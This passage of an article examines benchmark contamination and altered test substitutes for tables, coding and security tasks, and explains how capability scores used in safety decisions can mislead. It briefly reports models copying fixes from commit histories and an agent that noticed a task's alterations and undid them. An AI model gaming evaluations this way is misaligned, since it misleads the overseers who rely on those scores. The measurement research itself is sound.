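A perfect generator would produce fresh rows from the same population, as in a held-out test, but whatever a model had already learned about that population would still apply to them. Bordt and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the name and column headings of California Housing, along with sample rows from other tables, and asked for new rows. Only 0.1% of the rows it produced were copies, yet the correlations between columns matched those in the real data. With GPT-4, 10.4% were copies. GPT-3.5 could therefore already roughly generate this table from memory, and it would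 still have that knowledge when tested on a newly sampled copy.

As with practice on similar problems, whether this matters depends on what the score is meant to measure. It does no harm if the score measures how well a model predicts Californian house prices, but it gives the model an unfair advantage if the score measures how well it learns a new table from 20 examples, because it has in effect seen thousands.

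### How a copy can become easier or harder

Even a generator that copies nothing can change the best score any model could achieve. Suppose a table records a machine's temperature in ten equally common levels and whether the machine failed. At levels 1 to 5 it fails 10% of the time, and at levels 6 to 10 it fails 90% of the time. The best possible rule predicts failure from level 6 upwards and is right 90% of the time, because the remaining 10% is chance that no model can predict.

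Now suppose that a generator smooths the data by replacing each level's failure rate with the average of that level and its neighbours. Levels 5 and 6 lie on either side of the jump, so their rates become 37% and 63%, while the others stay as they were. Another generator might make the opposite mistake and always write down the more likely outcome:

| Table | Failure rate at levels 1–4 | Level 5 | Level 6 | Levels 7–10 | Best possible accuracy on this table | Accuracy on real rows after training on this table |
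|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 10% | 10% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Smoothed | 10% | 37% | 63% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Sharpened | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% |

A clean model that had learned the best rule would score 5 points lower on the smoothed copy than on the original. On the sharpened copy, the easier questions could mask an exposure gain of up to 10 points.

Checking each column separately would not reveal either fault, because all three tables have the same spread of temperatures and the same overall failure rate of 50%. The usual test of usefulness, shown in the last column, trains a model on synthetic rows and tests it on real ones. Both faulty copies also pass this test, because a model trained on either one learns the right rule.

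### What the published comparisons measure

Researchers mostly build table generators so that hospitals or banks can share data without exposing anyone's records, and they evaluate the generators with that purpose in mind. For example, Li and colleagues compared ten generators, including their own TabSSD, by training three standard methods on the synthetic rows and testing them on real ones.

Their score for tables where the model predicts a category is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), not accuracy. For a yes-or-no outcome, AUROC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen "yes" row a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" row. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A model can have a good AUROC and poor accuracy if it ranks rows well but sets the cutoff between "yes" and "no" in the wrong place.

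They also looked for copying. For each synthetic row, they checked whether its nearest real neighbour was in the training part of the table, which the generator had seen, or in the test part, which it hadn't:

> excess closeness = share of synthetic rows nearest to a training row − training rows' share of the real table

If 70% of the real rows were for training, about 70% of the synthetic rows should lie nearest to one of them by chance. A much higher share suggests that the generator has stayed too close to its source. The following figures are for Adult, Blood (a small table on blood donors) and Car (ratings of cars). Each cell gives the AUROC, with the share nearest to a training row in brackets:

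| Source of the training rows | Adult | Blood | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real table | 0.921 (67% expected) | 0.735 (70% expected) | 0.979 (70% expected) |
| SMOTE | 0.900 (94%) | 0.703 (87%) | 0.977 (100%) |
| NRGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.911 (70%) | 0.579 (94%) | 0.979 (100%) |
| CTGAN (neural network) | 0.877 (67%) | 0.796 (73%) | 0.792 (74%) |
| TabDiff (diffusion model) | 0.911 (71%) | 0.724 (73%) | 0.899 (72%) |
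| TabSSD (program written by a language model) | 0.900 (67%) | 0.704 (75%) | 0.958 (71%) |

On Adult, with 32,561 training rows, most generators do well. Results on the smaller tables are less reliable. On Blood, CTGAN's synthetic rows seem to be better for training than the real ones, even though CTGAN distorted that table's individual columns more than any other generator did. Part of this may be luck, since there were only 225 real rows to test on. On Car, NRGBoost matches the real data almost exactly, but nearly all its rows lie closest to a training row, so it may have achieved this largely by copying.

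Car is also poorly suited to synthesis because it lists every possible combination of its six descriptive columns once. Any valid row a generator produces is therefore already in the original, though perhaps with a different rating.

A substitute test needs synthetic rows as test questions, but these comparisons use them as training data. The relevant check would train several clean methods on synthetic rows and test them on other synthetic rows, then do the same with the real table. Both the scores and the ranking of the methods should agree. Bordt and colleagues applied this control to their altered tables, and a high AUROC on real rows cannot replace it. Averages over the whole table can also hide errors on small groups.

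### Copied rows and copied digits

A copied row puts the original question back into the test, along with its answer. The risk is greatest for small tables. In *Risk In Context*, Byun, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave seven generators 32, 64 or 128 rows from each of 35 tables, then tried to tell from the output which real rows a generator had seen. They ran 13 types of attack and recorded the score of the most successful one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is certainty. SMOTE averaged 0.83, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 0.67, and the other five averaged between 0.58 and 0.63. Leakage fell as the number of rows grew for every generator except SMOTE. For example, the score for TVAE, a neural network, fell from 0.67 with 32 rows to 0.59 with 128.

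Distance between rows can miss another form of copying. Ward, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Tables Leak*, found that generators based on language models often repeat strings of digits from the source. A synthetic row might keep a median income of 8.3252 from California Housing but move the district to the other end of the state. The two rows would be far apart by ordinary distance, even though the income digits match. Ward and colleagues wrote each row as a string and counted the single-character edits needed to turn one into another. On a baseball table, this attack identified all 128 rows that TabPFN had received as examples, while attacks based on ordinary distance failed. One of their remedies, altering digits as the model generates them, defeated the attack with little loss of data quality.

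These attacks measure a privacy threat, which is related to contamination but not the same. They show that a trace of a row has survived, but not that a tested model could use it. Still, a model that has memorised a table needs only a few distinctive digits to recognise a row, and removing those digits has little downside.

The generator may also have memorised the table. *Limited Reference, Reliable Generation* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, tested on a well-known table of heart patients, recovered the column names and produced realistic rows with some fields reproduced word for word. If GPT-4o had been the generator, it could have put rows from the table into the substitute even if they were not in its prompt. A check against only the rows in the prompt would miss these, so the check has to cover the whole published table.

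Kaggle has used synthetic tables on a large scale. In many of its Playground competitions, which are meant for practice, a generator fitted to a public dataset produces the training and test rows, and entrants may add the original dataset to their training data. Researchers can therefore easily measure how much the original data helps on its synthetic copy by training the same method with and without the original. These competitions are less suitable as evidence that a synthetic test is free of contamination, because entrants know which original to look for.

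Spaceship Titanic, a Kaggle table from 2022, avoids that problem by describing an imaginary disaster. Because the setting is invented, language models could not use much knowledge of the world on it. In the experiments of Bordt and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B scored 71% on the task version and 66% on the statistical version, a smaller drop than on ACS Income, where it fell from 77% to 59%. However, the invented setting also makes the table a different test from Titanic rather than a copy of it.

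### Planting a new pattern in an old table

A designer can change the table so that the question has a new answer, instead of hiding the old one. In *SLEUTHBENCH*, Jia, Remond-Tiedrez and colleagues (2026) start from six public tables, including California Housing and bicycle rental records, and cut each to 1,000 rows. They then plant a pattern and ask an AI model to find it. Some of the benchmark's 17 question templates are about what is wrong with the data, such as which column marks corrupted rows. Others are about how a column affects the outcome.

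One template is an inverted U, in which the outcome is highest at a middle value of some column and falls on both sides. A program called an injector chooses the column and the peak, adds the effect to the outcome, and records what it did. In the bicycle table, it might raise the rental count most at medium humidity and less when the air is drier or damper.

The planted effect could be too weak to notice beside the patterns already in the table, so a separate program, the validator, measures the edited data. It sorts the rows by the chosen column and divides them into five groups of equal size. It accepts the table only if the group with the highest average outcome contains the planted peak and the averages clearly rise and then fall. Some injectors try another column or random draw if the first attempt fails.

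The answer key then needs no human work. The column name comes from the injector's record. A program estimates the peak's position by fitting two smooth curves to the edited data and averaging their highest points, because the pattern already in the table may have shifted the peak from where the injector put it. A model has to name the right column and come within 5% of the estimated position. How strict this is depends on the column. For longitude, which runs from about −124 to −114 in California, 5% is around 6 degrees, more than half the range.

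Jia and colleagues tested six models on 70 edited tables, with one technical and one business wording for each question. The models could analyse the data with Python. In a second round, they could also consult ready-made statistical summaries, including fitted curves for single columns and for pairs. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Data-quality questions | Questions on a column's effect | All questions | All questions, with summaries |
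|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 77.6 | 18.8 | 50.7 | 66.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.2 | 29.7 | 59.3 | 75.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.5 | 45.3 | 67.1 | 82.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.8 | 71.9 | 80.0 | 82.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 85.5 | 51.6 | 70.0 | 84.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 82.9 | 34.4 | 60.7 | 69.3 |

The summaries helped almost entirely with questions about a column's effect, where the average rose from 41.9% to 68.0%. Many of the errors therefore seem to come from choosing the wrong analysis. In one case, GPT-5.6 Luna had to find the two columns of a traffic table that mattered most in combination. It chose weather description and month, which have 336 possible combinations across 1,000 rows. With so few rows per combination, some measures show strong patterns by chance. With the summaries, it chose the right pair, temperature and month.

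Even a model that has memorised every row of California Housing cannot recall where the injector put the peak, which gives this design an advantage over perturbed or resampled tables. However, the experiment did not test whether having seen the original table still helps, because the models answered questions only about edited versions of public tables. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge of the columns and the subject "may still help".

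A model that has memorized how humidity normally relates to bicycle rentals could detect that the relationship has changed and go straight to the edited column, or it might give the old answer. Researchers could separate these effects of memorization by planting the same patterns in tables that no model has seen, or by training a model on the unedited tables and testing it again.

SleuthBench also cannot measure how inflated a model's score on the original prediction task was, because its questions are different and it has no original score to compare with. It is better understood as a new test that uses realistic data. Running the injectors with a new random seed easily produces fresh tables, but the 17 templates stay the same, and developers could train their models to look for those patterns.

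### Rewriting only the description

Sometimes the instructions identify a dataset before a model opens the file. MLE-bench consists of 75 past Kaggle competitions, in which an AI agent has to build and train a prediction model. Its developers rewrote all the competition descriptions by hand, removing the competition's name, every mention of Kaggle, and anything an entrant didn't strictly need. GPT-4o, running in a program that repeatedly prompted it to improve its solution, won a medal in 8.5% of attempts with the original descriptions and 8.4% with the rewritten ones.

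The standard errors were 0.6 and 1.0 points, so the experiment could have missed a true difference of about 2 points, or a quarter of the score. The developers also measured how well GPT-4o's base model could predict the text of each competition's page and its most popular discussion posts, which is a rough sign of whether that text was in the training data. GPT-4o did no better in the competitions whose text the base model predicted more accurately.

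Rewriting a description may also make the task harder. *ML2B* (Trofimova, Shamina and colleagues, 2025) compared disguised descriptions with its own short, structured ones on ten competitions that the two benchmarks share. The structured descriptions led to working solutions in all three attempts, while the disguised ones led to failures on five competitions. A harder description and the loss of any benefit from prior exposure would both lower a score, so GPT-4o's nearly identical results suggest that neither had much effect on that model.

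But the developers disguised only the descriptions. The data files kept their published columns and values, which an agent normally looks at before it writes any code. An early version of GPT-4 could continue the rows of Kaggle's Titanic file after seeing the first few. A model that recognises a table from its contents can recall winning strategies even if the instructions disguise the competition. The experiment is therefore evidence that GPT-4o did not depend on the name and wording of the task, but it does not show how much GPT-4o gained from knowing the data.

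## Altered copies of programming and agent tasks

Programming tasks suit substitution well because a computer can check much of the altered version. Someone who rewrites a program can run its tests to see whether it still behaves the same way, whereas a person has to judge whether the old answer still applies to a reworded history question.

SWE-bench is a widely used collection of programming tasks for AI agents, which are language models that can run commands and edit files. Each task gives the agent a real report of a bug or missing feature, called an issue, and the software project as it stood before its maintainers dealt with the issue. The agent edits the code, and hidden tests grade the result. Some of these tests fail at the start and should pass after the repair, while the others already pass and should keep passing. Before the agent starts work, an altered copy of the project should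 therefore give exactly the same test results as the original. For a self-contained puzzle, the designer can also run the stored solution on the altered copy.

Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *A Jagged Frontier*, checked 14 kinds of code change in this way on three open-source projects with about 43,000 tests in total, and no test result changed. But this method checks only the behavior that the tests cover, and many projects have gaps in their tests. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) cites a finding that agents can pass 5.3% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 that engineers had reviewed, without fixing the issue.

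### What designers change

The simplest change to code is to rename its variables, functions and files. A designer can also restructure the code, for instance by using a different kind of loop, swapping the branches of a condition or adding lines that never run. This function adds up an order and subtracts a discount if the total exceeds 100:

```python
def order_total(prices, discount):
    total = 0
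    for price in prices:
        total += price
    if total > 100:
        total -= discount
    return total
```

After renaming and restructuring, it might look like this:

```python
def f(var1, var2):
    var3 = 0
    var4 = 0
    while var4 < len(var1):
        var3 += var1[var4]
        var4 += 1
    if var3 <= 60 + 40:
        return var3
    return var3 - var2
```

For prices of 70 and 50 and a discount of 10, both versions return 110.

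In *Is Your Benchmark Still Useful?*, Guan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) applied changes like these to CRUXEval, a benchmark in which a model predicts what a short function returns. Renaming the variables lowered DeepSeek V3's score of 65.8% by only 2 to 3 points. Writing constants as small calculations, like the 60 + 40 above, lowered it by 19 points and lowered the nine other models' scores by 9 to 25 points.

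Those larger drops are hard to interpret. Only 455 of the 800 functions contain a constant to rewrite, and Guan and colleagues seem to compare the altered versions of those 455 with all 800 originals. If functions with constants were already harder, the comparison exaggerates the drop. The calculations also add work for a model that has to predict the result without running the code, so an uncontaminated model would probably lose points too.

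A designer can instead rewrite the problem statement and leave the code unchanged. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) used a language model to reword programming-contest problems, had people check the meaning, and reran the tests to confirm that solutions to the originals still passed. The tests run only the code, so they can't show whether the new wording is as clear as the old. That matters because *RealSWE* (2026) reports that changing the information and style of a request can substantially change coding agents' scores.

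A larger change moves the same algorithm to a new setting. In an example from *DyCodeEval* (Chen, Pusarla and Ray, 2025), the original problem asks for a function that splits a string into words at commas or spaces. In the new version, the developer of a recommendation system needs to break users' posts into words for analysis. The required program is the same, so the old solution and tests still apply.

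### OpenAI's case against SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI announced in February 2026 that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that models had seen some of the tasks and that many of the tests were faulty.

To look for contamination, OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three other models about every task, for up to 15 turns each. Because GPT-5 had access to the official fixes, another model checked the strongest cases to confirm that its prompts hadn't revealed too much. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a code comment from one fix word for word. Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a task's description and the exact code change when given only the task's ID. GPT-5.2 reproduced a fix when given a short piece of the issue.

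OpenAI published examples but not the share of tasks each model remembered. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, estimated that share by revealing each issue to a model piece by piece while experts checked its responses for details it had not yet received. For every model they evaluated, they found signs of leakage in more than 65% of tasks and recall of the fix or its tests in more than 18%. The lower figure is more convincing, because a model that knows a project well could often guess which file an issue concerns.

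OpenAI also had engineers audit the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the issue did not specify. For example, one task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name does not appear in the issue, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features that the task did not describe. One SymPy fix had resolved three issues, and its tests checked all three, but the task described only one.

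Faulty tests can also increase the advantage of having seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue did not explicitly request. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the web framework Django. An equally skilled model without that memory would probably have failed.

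Altering a task like this would not repair it. If a designer renamed `edit_only` throughout the project and its tests, models could no longer recall the right name, but the issue would still not include it. The change would remove the exposure gain, and almost no model could pass the altered task.

### SWE-bench Pro: less contamination, but many broken tasks

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. OpenAI had found fewer and milder cases of contamination there, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety announced that its public dashboard would also switch to the benchmark, partly to ground discussions of AI safety.

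Over eight months, the best models went from passing 23.3% of the tasks to passing 80.3%. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too and published the results in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post about a separate audit, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%. The estimates are compatible because OpenAI also counted tasks that are too easy to pass.

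Overly strict tests and vague or misleading instructions lower scores by making good solutions fail, while tests that check too little raise scores by letting incomplete solutions pass. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, and those passes are poor evidence of skill. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the logs of past changes.

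Using a test that no model has seen solves only part of the problem. Kio (2024), in *SWE-bench-secret*, built 457 private tasks in the format of SWE-bench and reported that agents did significantly worse on a sample of them than on public tasks. Contamination could explain the gap, but the private tasks were entirely different from the public ones, so they may also have been harder or had faultier tests. Altered copies of the same tasks allow a closer comparison.

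### Programming problems in new settings

Chen, Pusarla and Ray used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rewrite the problems in MBPP and HumanEval, another set of short Python exercises, with new settings. They then deliberately contaminated some small models by training them on the original problems. These figures show how often at least one of three attempts passed all the tests. Each attempt at a rewritten problem used a different rewrite.

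| Model | Original problems | Rewritten problems |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 22% | 17% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, trained on the originals | 82% | 13% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35% | 31% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, trained on the originals | 88% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72% | 64% |

Training on the originals raised scores on them by more than 50 points but lowered scores on the rewritten problems. This training probably damaged the models' general ability, which makes it an extreme case. In ordinary training, any test problems are mixed with a vast amount of other text, which may also include the same algorithms in other settings. For example, Olmo 3's training data contained at least one semantic duplicate of every MBPP problem.

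The six models without this extra training also scored 4 to 11 points lower on the rewritten problems. Some of them may have seen the originals anyway, but the rewrites may also be harder. Chen, Pusarla and Ray acknowledge that some rewrites include so much extra information that they could confuse a reader. In a manual check, 95% of the rewrites were consistent with the original problem. When the cheaper Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote them, only 83% were.

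Guan and colleagues ran a similar contamination experiment on CRUXEval with a small Qwen model. Training on the benchmark roughly tripled the model's score on the original problems but barely changed its score on copies that combined new variable names, different loops and rewritten constants. Other combinations of changes left the model with some advantage.

### Altered software projects

Chen, Yang and colleagues altered SWE-bench Verified in four ways. They reworded the issues, replaced the projects' own names, reordered functions within files, and rewrote the code near each bug without fixing it. To replace the names, a program translates everything the agent sees and translates its commands back. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might appear as `LedgerSuite`. These are the percentages of tasks solved, averaged over three altered copies of each task:

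| Version | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.6 | 46.8 | 72.8 |
| Issue reworded | 44.6 | 46.8 | 70.8 |
| Names replaced | 37.2 | 40.4 | 66.8 |
| Functions reordered | 43.0 | 43.4 | 72.0 |
| Code near the bug rewritten | 43.4 | 44.6 | 70.0 |
| All four changes | 36.2 | 35.6 | 66.8 |

A fourth model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, fell from 56.7% to 42.3%, but the researchers tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage.

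To test whether the changes simply made the tasks harder, they applied all four to 110 tasks newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 17.27% of them (19 tasks) both with and without the changes. This is the right kind of control, but the sample is too small to settle the question. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4-mini solved about a quarter fewer tasks with the changes. The same drop here would be only four or five tasks, which chance could hide.

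The number of actions the model took is more informative. With all four changes, GPT-5.4-mini took 76% more actions on SWE-bench Verified but only 8% more on the new tasks. Most of the extra actions went into finding the relevant code, which suggests that the original names had helped the model locate code in projects it had seen in training.

However, a model can know a popular project such as Django without having seen the test. If it has read the documentation, it knows where to look, as an experienced developer would. Replacing the names removes this useful knowledge along with any memory of the fix. In one Django task, an agent reached the same fix in 37 actions with the original names and 217 with the new ones. The new names may also make some tasks unfair. If the hidden tests require a new function whose name follows the project's conventions, an agent that sees only invented names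 is unlikely to guess it.

Mahmud and colleagues aimed to measure robustness, but their results also bear on contamination. They took 28 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from SWE-bench Pro and tested four models (Qwen 3.6-27B, Kimi K2.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and MiniMax M2.5), each in two agent programs. Each pairing of model and program attempted every original task 20 times and each of its 20 altered copies once. The average success rate was lower on the altered copies in 13 of the 16 combinations of model, program and benchmark, and the difference was statistically significant in six. The largest drop was 6.7 points, for Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, and three tasks accounted for about two-thirds of it.

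These drops were larger on SWE-bench Pro than on SWE-bench Verified, averaging 1.9 points against 1.3 in one agent program and 3.7 against 1.9 in the other. If they came from memory of the original code, they should have been larger on Verified, which models remember better. The result therefore suggests that the alterations made the tasks harder, although there were too few tasks to be sure. Some alterations were bound to do so, because they planted unused code containing words from the issue. In one task, Opus 4.5 searched for such a word and was confused by the false matches. In another, MiniMax M2.5 noticed the alterations in the commit history and undid them all, so a designer also has to hide the evidence that a task is a copy.

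### Security puzzles

In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) altered security puzzles in which the solver exploits a deliberate weakness in a program to find a secret text, the flag. They took 16 Python puzzles from two public collections and produced 24 versions of each, including the original. They automatically ran the stored solution on every version to confirm that it still worked. Nine models in 13 configurations then made five attempts at each version, with a limit of 200,000 tokens per attempt.

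| Version | Attempts that found the flag |
|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% |
| Names replaced | 97.3% |
| Meaningless or misleading comments added | 97.0% |
| Loops that never run added | 88.5% |
| Unused loops, conditions and functions added, plus comments | 64.0% |
| The same additions, with names replaced | 55.7% |
| Code compressed and its text encrypted | 28.4% |

Replacing the names made almost no difference, unlike in SWE-bench Verified. A likely reason is that a puzzle is short enough to read in full, whereas an agent in a large project relies on names to find the right file.

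The larger drops come mainly from added difficulty. The model ran out of tokens in 97.9% of failures and submitted three wrong flags in only 1.1%. Models also used nearly twice as many tools on the version with all four additions as on the original. Honarvar and colleagues had deliberately chosen puzzles that models could already solve, so scores had little room to rise. The experiment shows how much extra work the models could handle within the token limit, but little about whether they had memorised the puzzles.

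Wrong answers sometimes give clearer evidence of memorisation than a lower score does. *When Names Disappear* (2025) changed the inputs to programs and asked models for the new outputs. Some models, including GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, sometimes gave the outputs for the original inputs, which added difficulty can hardly explain. But a benchmark being public doesn't prove that memorisation inflates its scores. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) tested eight code models and found unexpectedly little advantage from memorisation on CVE-Fixes and Defects4J, two widely used public benchmarks often suspected of leakage.

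### Why the direction of the error matters for safety

Developers also use coding and security tests to decide whether a model is dangerous. OpenAI tracks such scores under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, and its *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* warned in 2024 that a flawed test could lead it to underestimate or overestimate a model's abilities. Contamination makes a model look more capable than it is, so a developer might delay a release or add safeguards unnecessarily. If a synthetic substitute is accidentally harder than the original test, the developer might underestimate the model and release it without safeguards it needs.

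Suppose a company requires extra safeguards for any model that solves 70% of a set of security puzzles. A model with the average scores from Honarvar and colleagues' experiment would solve 98.0% of the originals, far above the threshold, but only 55.7% of the version with renamed and added code. Both versions contain the same security weakness. Nearly all the failures came from the token limit, so an attacker willing to pay for more tokens might well succeed.

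Natural-looking alterations can also have this effect. *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) reports that changes taken from real projects confused agents looking for security flaws, even though the programs still passed their tests. The researchers propose such changes as a defence against attackers, but in a safety test the same changes could hide an agent's ability to attack unaltered code.

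Contamination becomes the greater danger when a high score is reassuring. If a company wants to rely on a model to find flaws in its software, contamination could make the model seem more dependable than it is, while a substitute test that is too hard would only make the company too cautious.

A low score on a substitute is weak evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability until someone has checked why the model failed and tried a larger budget. The score on the original is a useful second figure because contamination tends to raise it. But it isn't a reliable upper limit on the model's ability, since faulty tests, like those in SWE-bench Verified, can reject correct solutions.

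## Whether alteration removes the advantage of having seen the original

Most of the models in the experiments so far came from companies that keep their training data secret, so a lower score on an altered test could have several causes. Sun and colleagues avoided this problem by contaminating models on purpose and testing each one before and after it had seen the original. This let them measure how much of the advantage carried over to 20 kinds of substitute.

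They started with 14 open models and looked for signs that any had been trained on the benchmarks. One check asked a model to supply a missing wrong answer option. Another tested whether it gave the questions a higher probability in their published order than in a shuffled one, and a third measured the probability it gave to the least expected words. Four models failed. The remaining ten had between 3 and 34 billion parameters and were all from 2024 or earlier. Some passed narrowly. Microsoft's Phi-3-medium scored p = 0.050 on MMLU, and anything lower would have excluded it. These checks test for memorization of the published text, so a model trained on semantic duplicates could pass.

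Four of the five benchmarks were MMLU, GSM8K, TruthfulQA and the school science question set ARC-Challenge. The fifth, RepliQA, asks about fictional subjects, so no model could have known the answers beforehand.

The researchers then trained each model on each original test in two ways. For mild contamination, they mixed three copies of the test with 20,000 ordinary instructions and answers and trained the model on the mixture once. For intensive contamination, they trained it on the test alone three times. Even mild contamination gives the model heavy exposure to the test, since three copies of a 1,000-question test make up 13% of the mixture. On average, mild contamination raised scores by 6.9 points on MMLU, 11.5 on GSM8K, 18.1 on TruthfulQA and 26.5 on RepliQA.

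### Fidelity and contamination resistance on ten questions

Sun and colleagues record each result as right or wrong, question by question, and count how often two such lists disagree:

> fidelity = 1 − share of questions on which a clean model's result differs between original and substitute
>
> contamination resistance = 1 − share of substitute questions on which a model's result differs before and after it trains on the original

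Suppose a test has ten questions, and 1 stands for a correct answer:

| Model | Test | Results on questions 1 to 10 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Original | 1 1 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 | 6 |
| Clean | Substitute | 1 1 1 1 1 0 1 0 0 0 | 6 |
| Trained on the original | Original | 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 0 | 9 |
| Trained on the original | Substitute | 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 0 0 | 8 |

The clean model gets the same score on both tests, but its results differ on questions 6 and 7, so fidelity is 0.8. Training on the original test changes the results for questions 6 and 8 on the substitute, so the substitute's contamination resistance is also 0.8. The same training changes the results for questions 7, 8 and 9 on the unaltered test, so its resistance is 0.7. The substitute therefore resists contamination only slightly better than the unaltered test.

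In this example, having seen the original adds 3 correct answers on the original test and 2 on the substitute, so the gap between the two scores reflects only a third of the gain on the original.

Resistance counts changes in both directions. If training had made the model get question 6 right and question 1 wrong, the substitute score would have stayed at 6, but resistance would still be 0.8. This matters because any further training changes some of a model's answers. On the unaltered GSM8K, mild contamination changed a quarter of the results but raised scores by only 11.5 points. Roughly 18% of the problems must have gone from wrong to right and 7% from right to wrong, and memory of the answers can't explain the 7%. Training a second copy of each model on the ordinary instructions alone would have shown how many changes to expect without contamination.

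### Heavier edits resist better but change more

These are the average results after mild contamination for some of the 20 methods. Sun and colleagues did not apply the last four to RepliQA.

| Method | MMLU: fidelity | MMLU: resistance | RepliQA: fidelity | RepliQA: resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.000 | 0.882 | 1.000 | 0.709 |
| Synonyms | 0.935 | 0.888 | 0.964 | 0.773 |
| Clean-Eval | 0.881 | 0.886 | 0.964 | 0.810 |
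| ITD | 0.836 | 0.899 | 0.963 | 0.801 |
| MPA | 0.686 | 0.901 | 0.957 | 0.871 |
| Translation into Chinese | 0.761 | 0.880 | 0.962 | 0.966 |
| Mimicking | 0.696 | 0.912 | – | – |
| Application extension | 0.658 | 0.942 | – | – |
| Analysis extension | 0.666 | 0.970 | – | – |
| Remember-understand extension | 0.655 | 0.971 | – | – |

On a sample of 1,000 MMLU questions, training on the original test changed an average of 118 results on the unaltered questions and 99 on MPA's version. That is 19 fewer changes, but switching to MPA's version also changed a clean model's result on 314 questions.

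No rewording method had significantly higher resistance than the unaltered test on all five benchmarks, and none of the 20 methods did well on both measures. Improvement on all five benchmarks is a demanding standard, though, and MPA and ITD, which combine several edits, did significantly better than the unaltered test on some, including MMLU, TruthfulQA and RepliQA.

The MMLU figures are not enough to determine how much of the exposure gain remained after alteration. The average gain on the unaltered test was 6.9 points, and 9.9% of results changed on MPA's version, but those changes could include all of the gain or none of it.

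RepliQA gives a clearer answer. The published gains and losses imply that clean models got only about 4% of its questions right, presumably because they had to answer without the documents that contain the facts. Nearly every changed result is therefore an answer that the model learned from the test. Out of a gain of 26 points, at most 23 survived the synonyms, at most 13 survived MPA and at most 3 survived translation into Chinese. Heavy rewording can evidently interfere with a model's memory of isolated facts. (The last figure may be too low if the grader rejected correct answers written in Chinese.)

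Translation had no such effect on GSM8K, perhaps because the numbers in a word problem stay the same in any language. Resistance was 0.744 in Chinese and 0.748 for the unaltered problems.

### Floors, ceilings and new questions

RepliQA's high fidelity means very little. If a model answers 4% of the questions correctly on each of two tests, its results can differ on at most 8% of the question pairs, so fidelity cannot fall below 0.92 however much the questions change. The Chinese translation's fidelity of 0.962 is about what we would expect if clean models had failed every translated question.

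The opposite problem may affect the extensions, in which GPT-4o writes new questions and their answers. If clean models answered every new question correctly, fidelity would equal their accuracy on the originals. Judging again by the gains and losses, that accuracy was roughly 60% on MMLU and 70% on ARC-Challenge. The remember-understand extension's fidelity was close to this, at 0.655 on MMLU and 0.766 on ARC-Challenge. Its resistance of 0.971 could therefore mean that the new questions were so easy that models got them right with or without contamination, although some of the generated questions look harder than the originals.

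A wrong answer key does not necessarily lower resistance either. In one remember-understand question, about the definition of a moral wrong, GPT-4o marked option A as correct, but a human expert chose D. A model that picks D both before and after contamination counts as perfectly resistant on that question.

Fidelity is also a poor measure for new questions. Take two different questions of equal difficulty, and suppose that a clean model answers each correctly 80% of the time, independently of the other. Its results agree if both answers are right or both are wrong:

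> 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

A fresh set of questions from the same source would be an ideal held-out test, but its fidelity would be only about 0.68, or 0.52 at an accuracy of 60%. Low fidelity therefore doesn't mean that a substitute made of new items is a bad test. Its makers need to show that the two datasets match as a whole.

For a reworded question, by contrast, it is fair to expect the same result, though some of the disagreement still comes from the models. Shuffling the answer options on MMLU, which leaves the question intact, gave a fidelity of 0.814, meaning that clean models switched between right and wrong on 19% of the questions. Newer and larger models may be more consistent.

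### Training on rewordings

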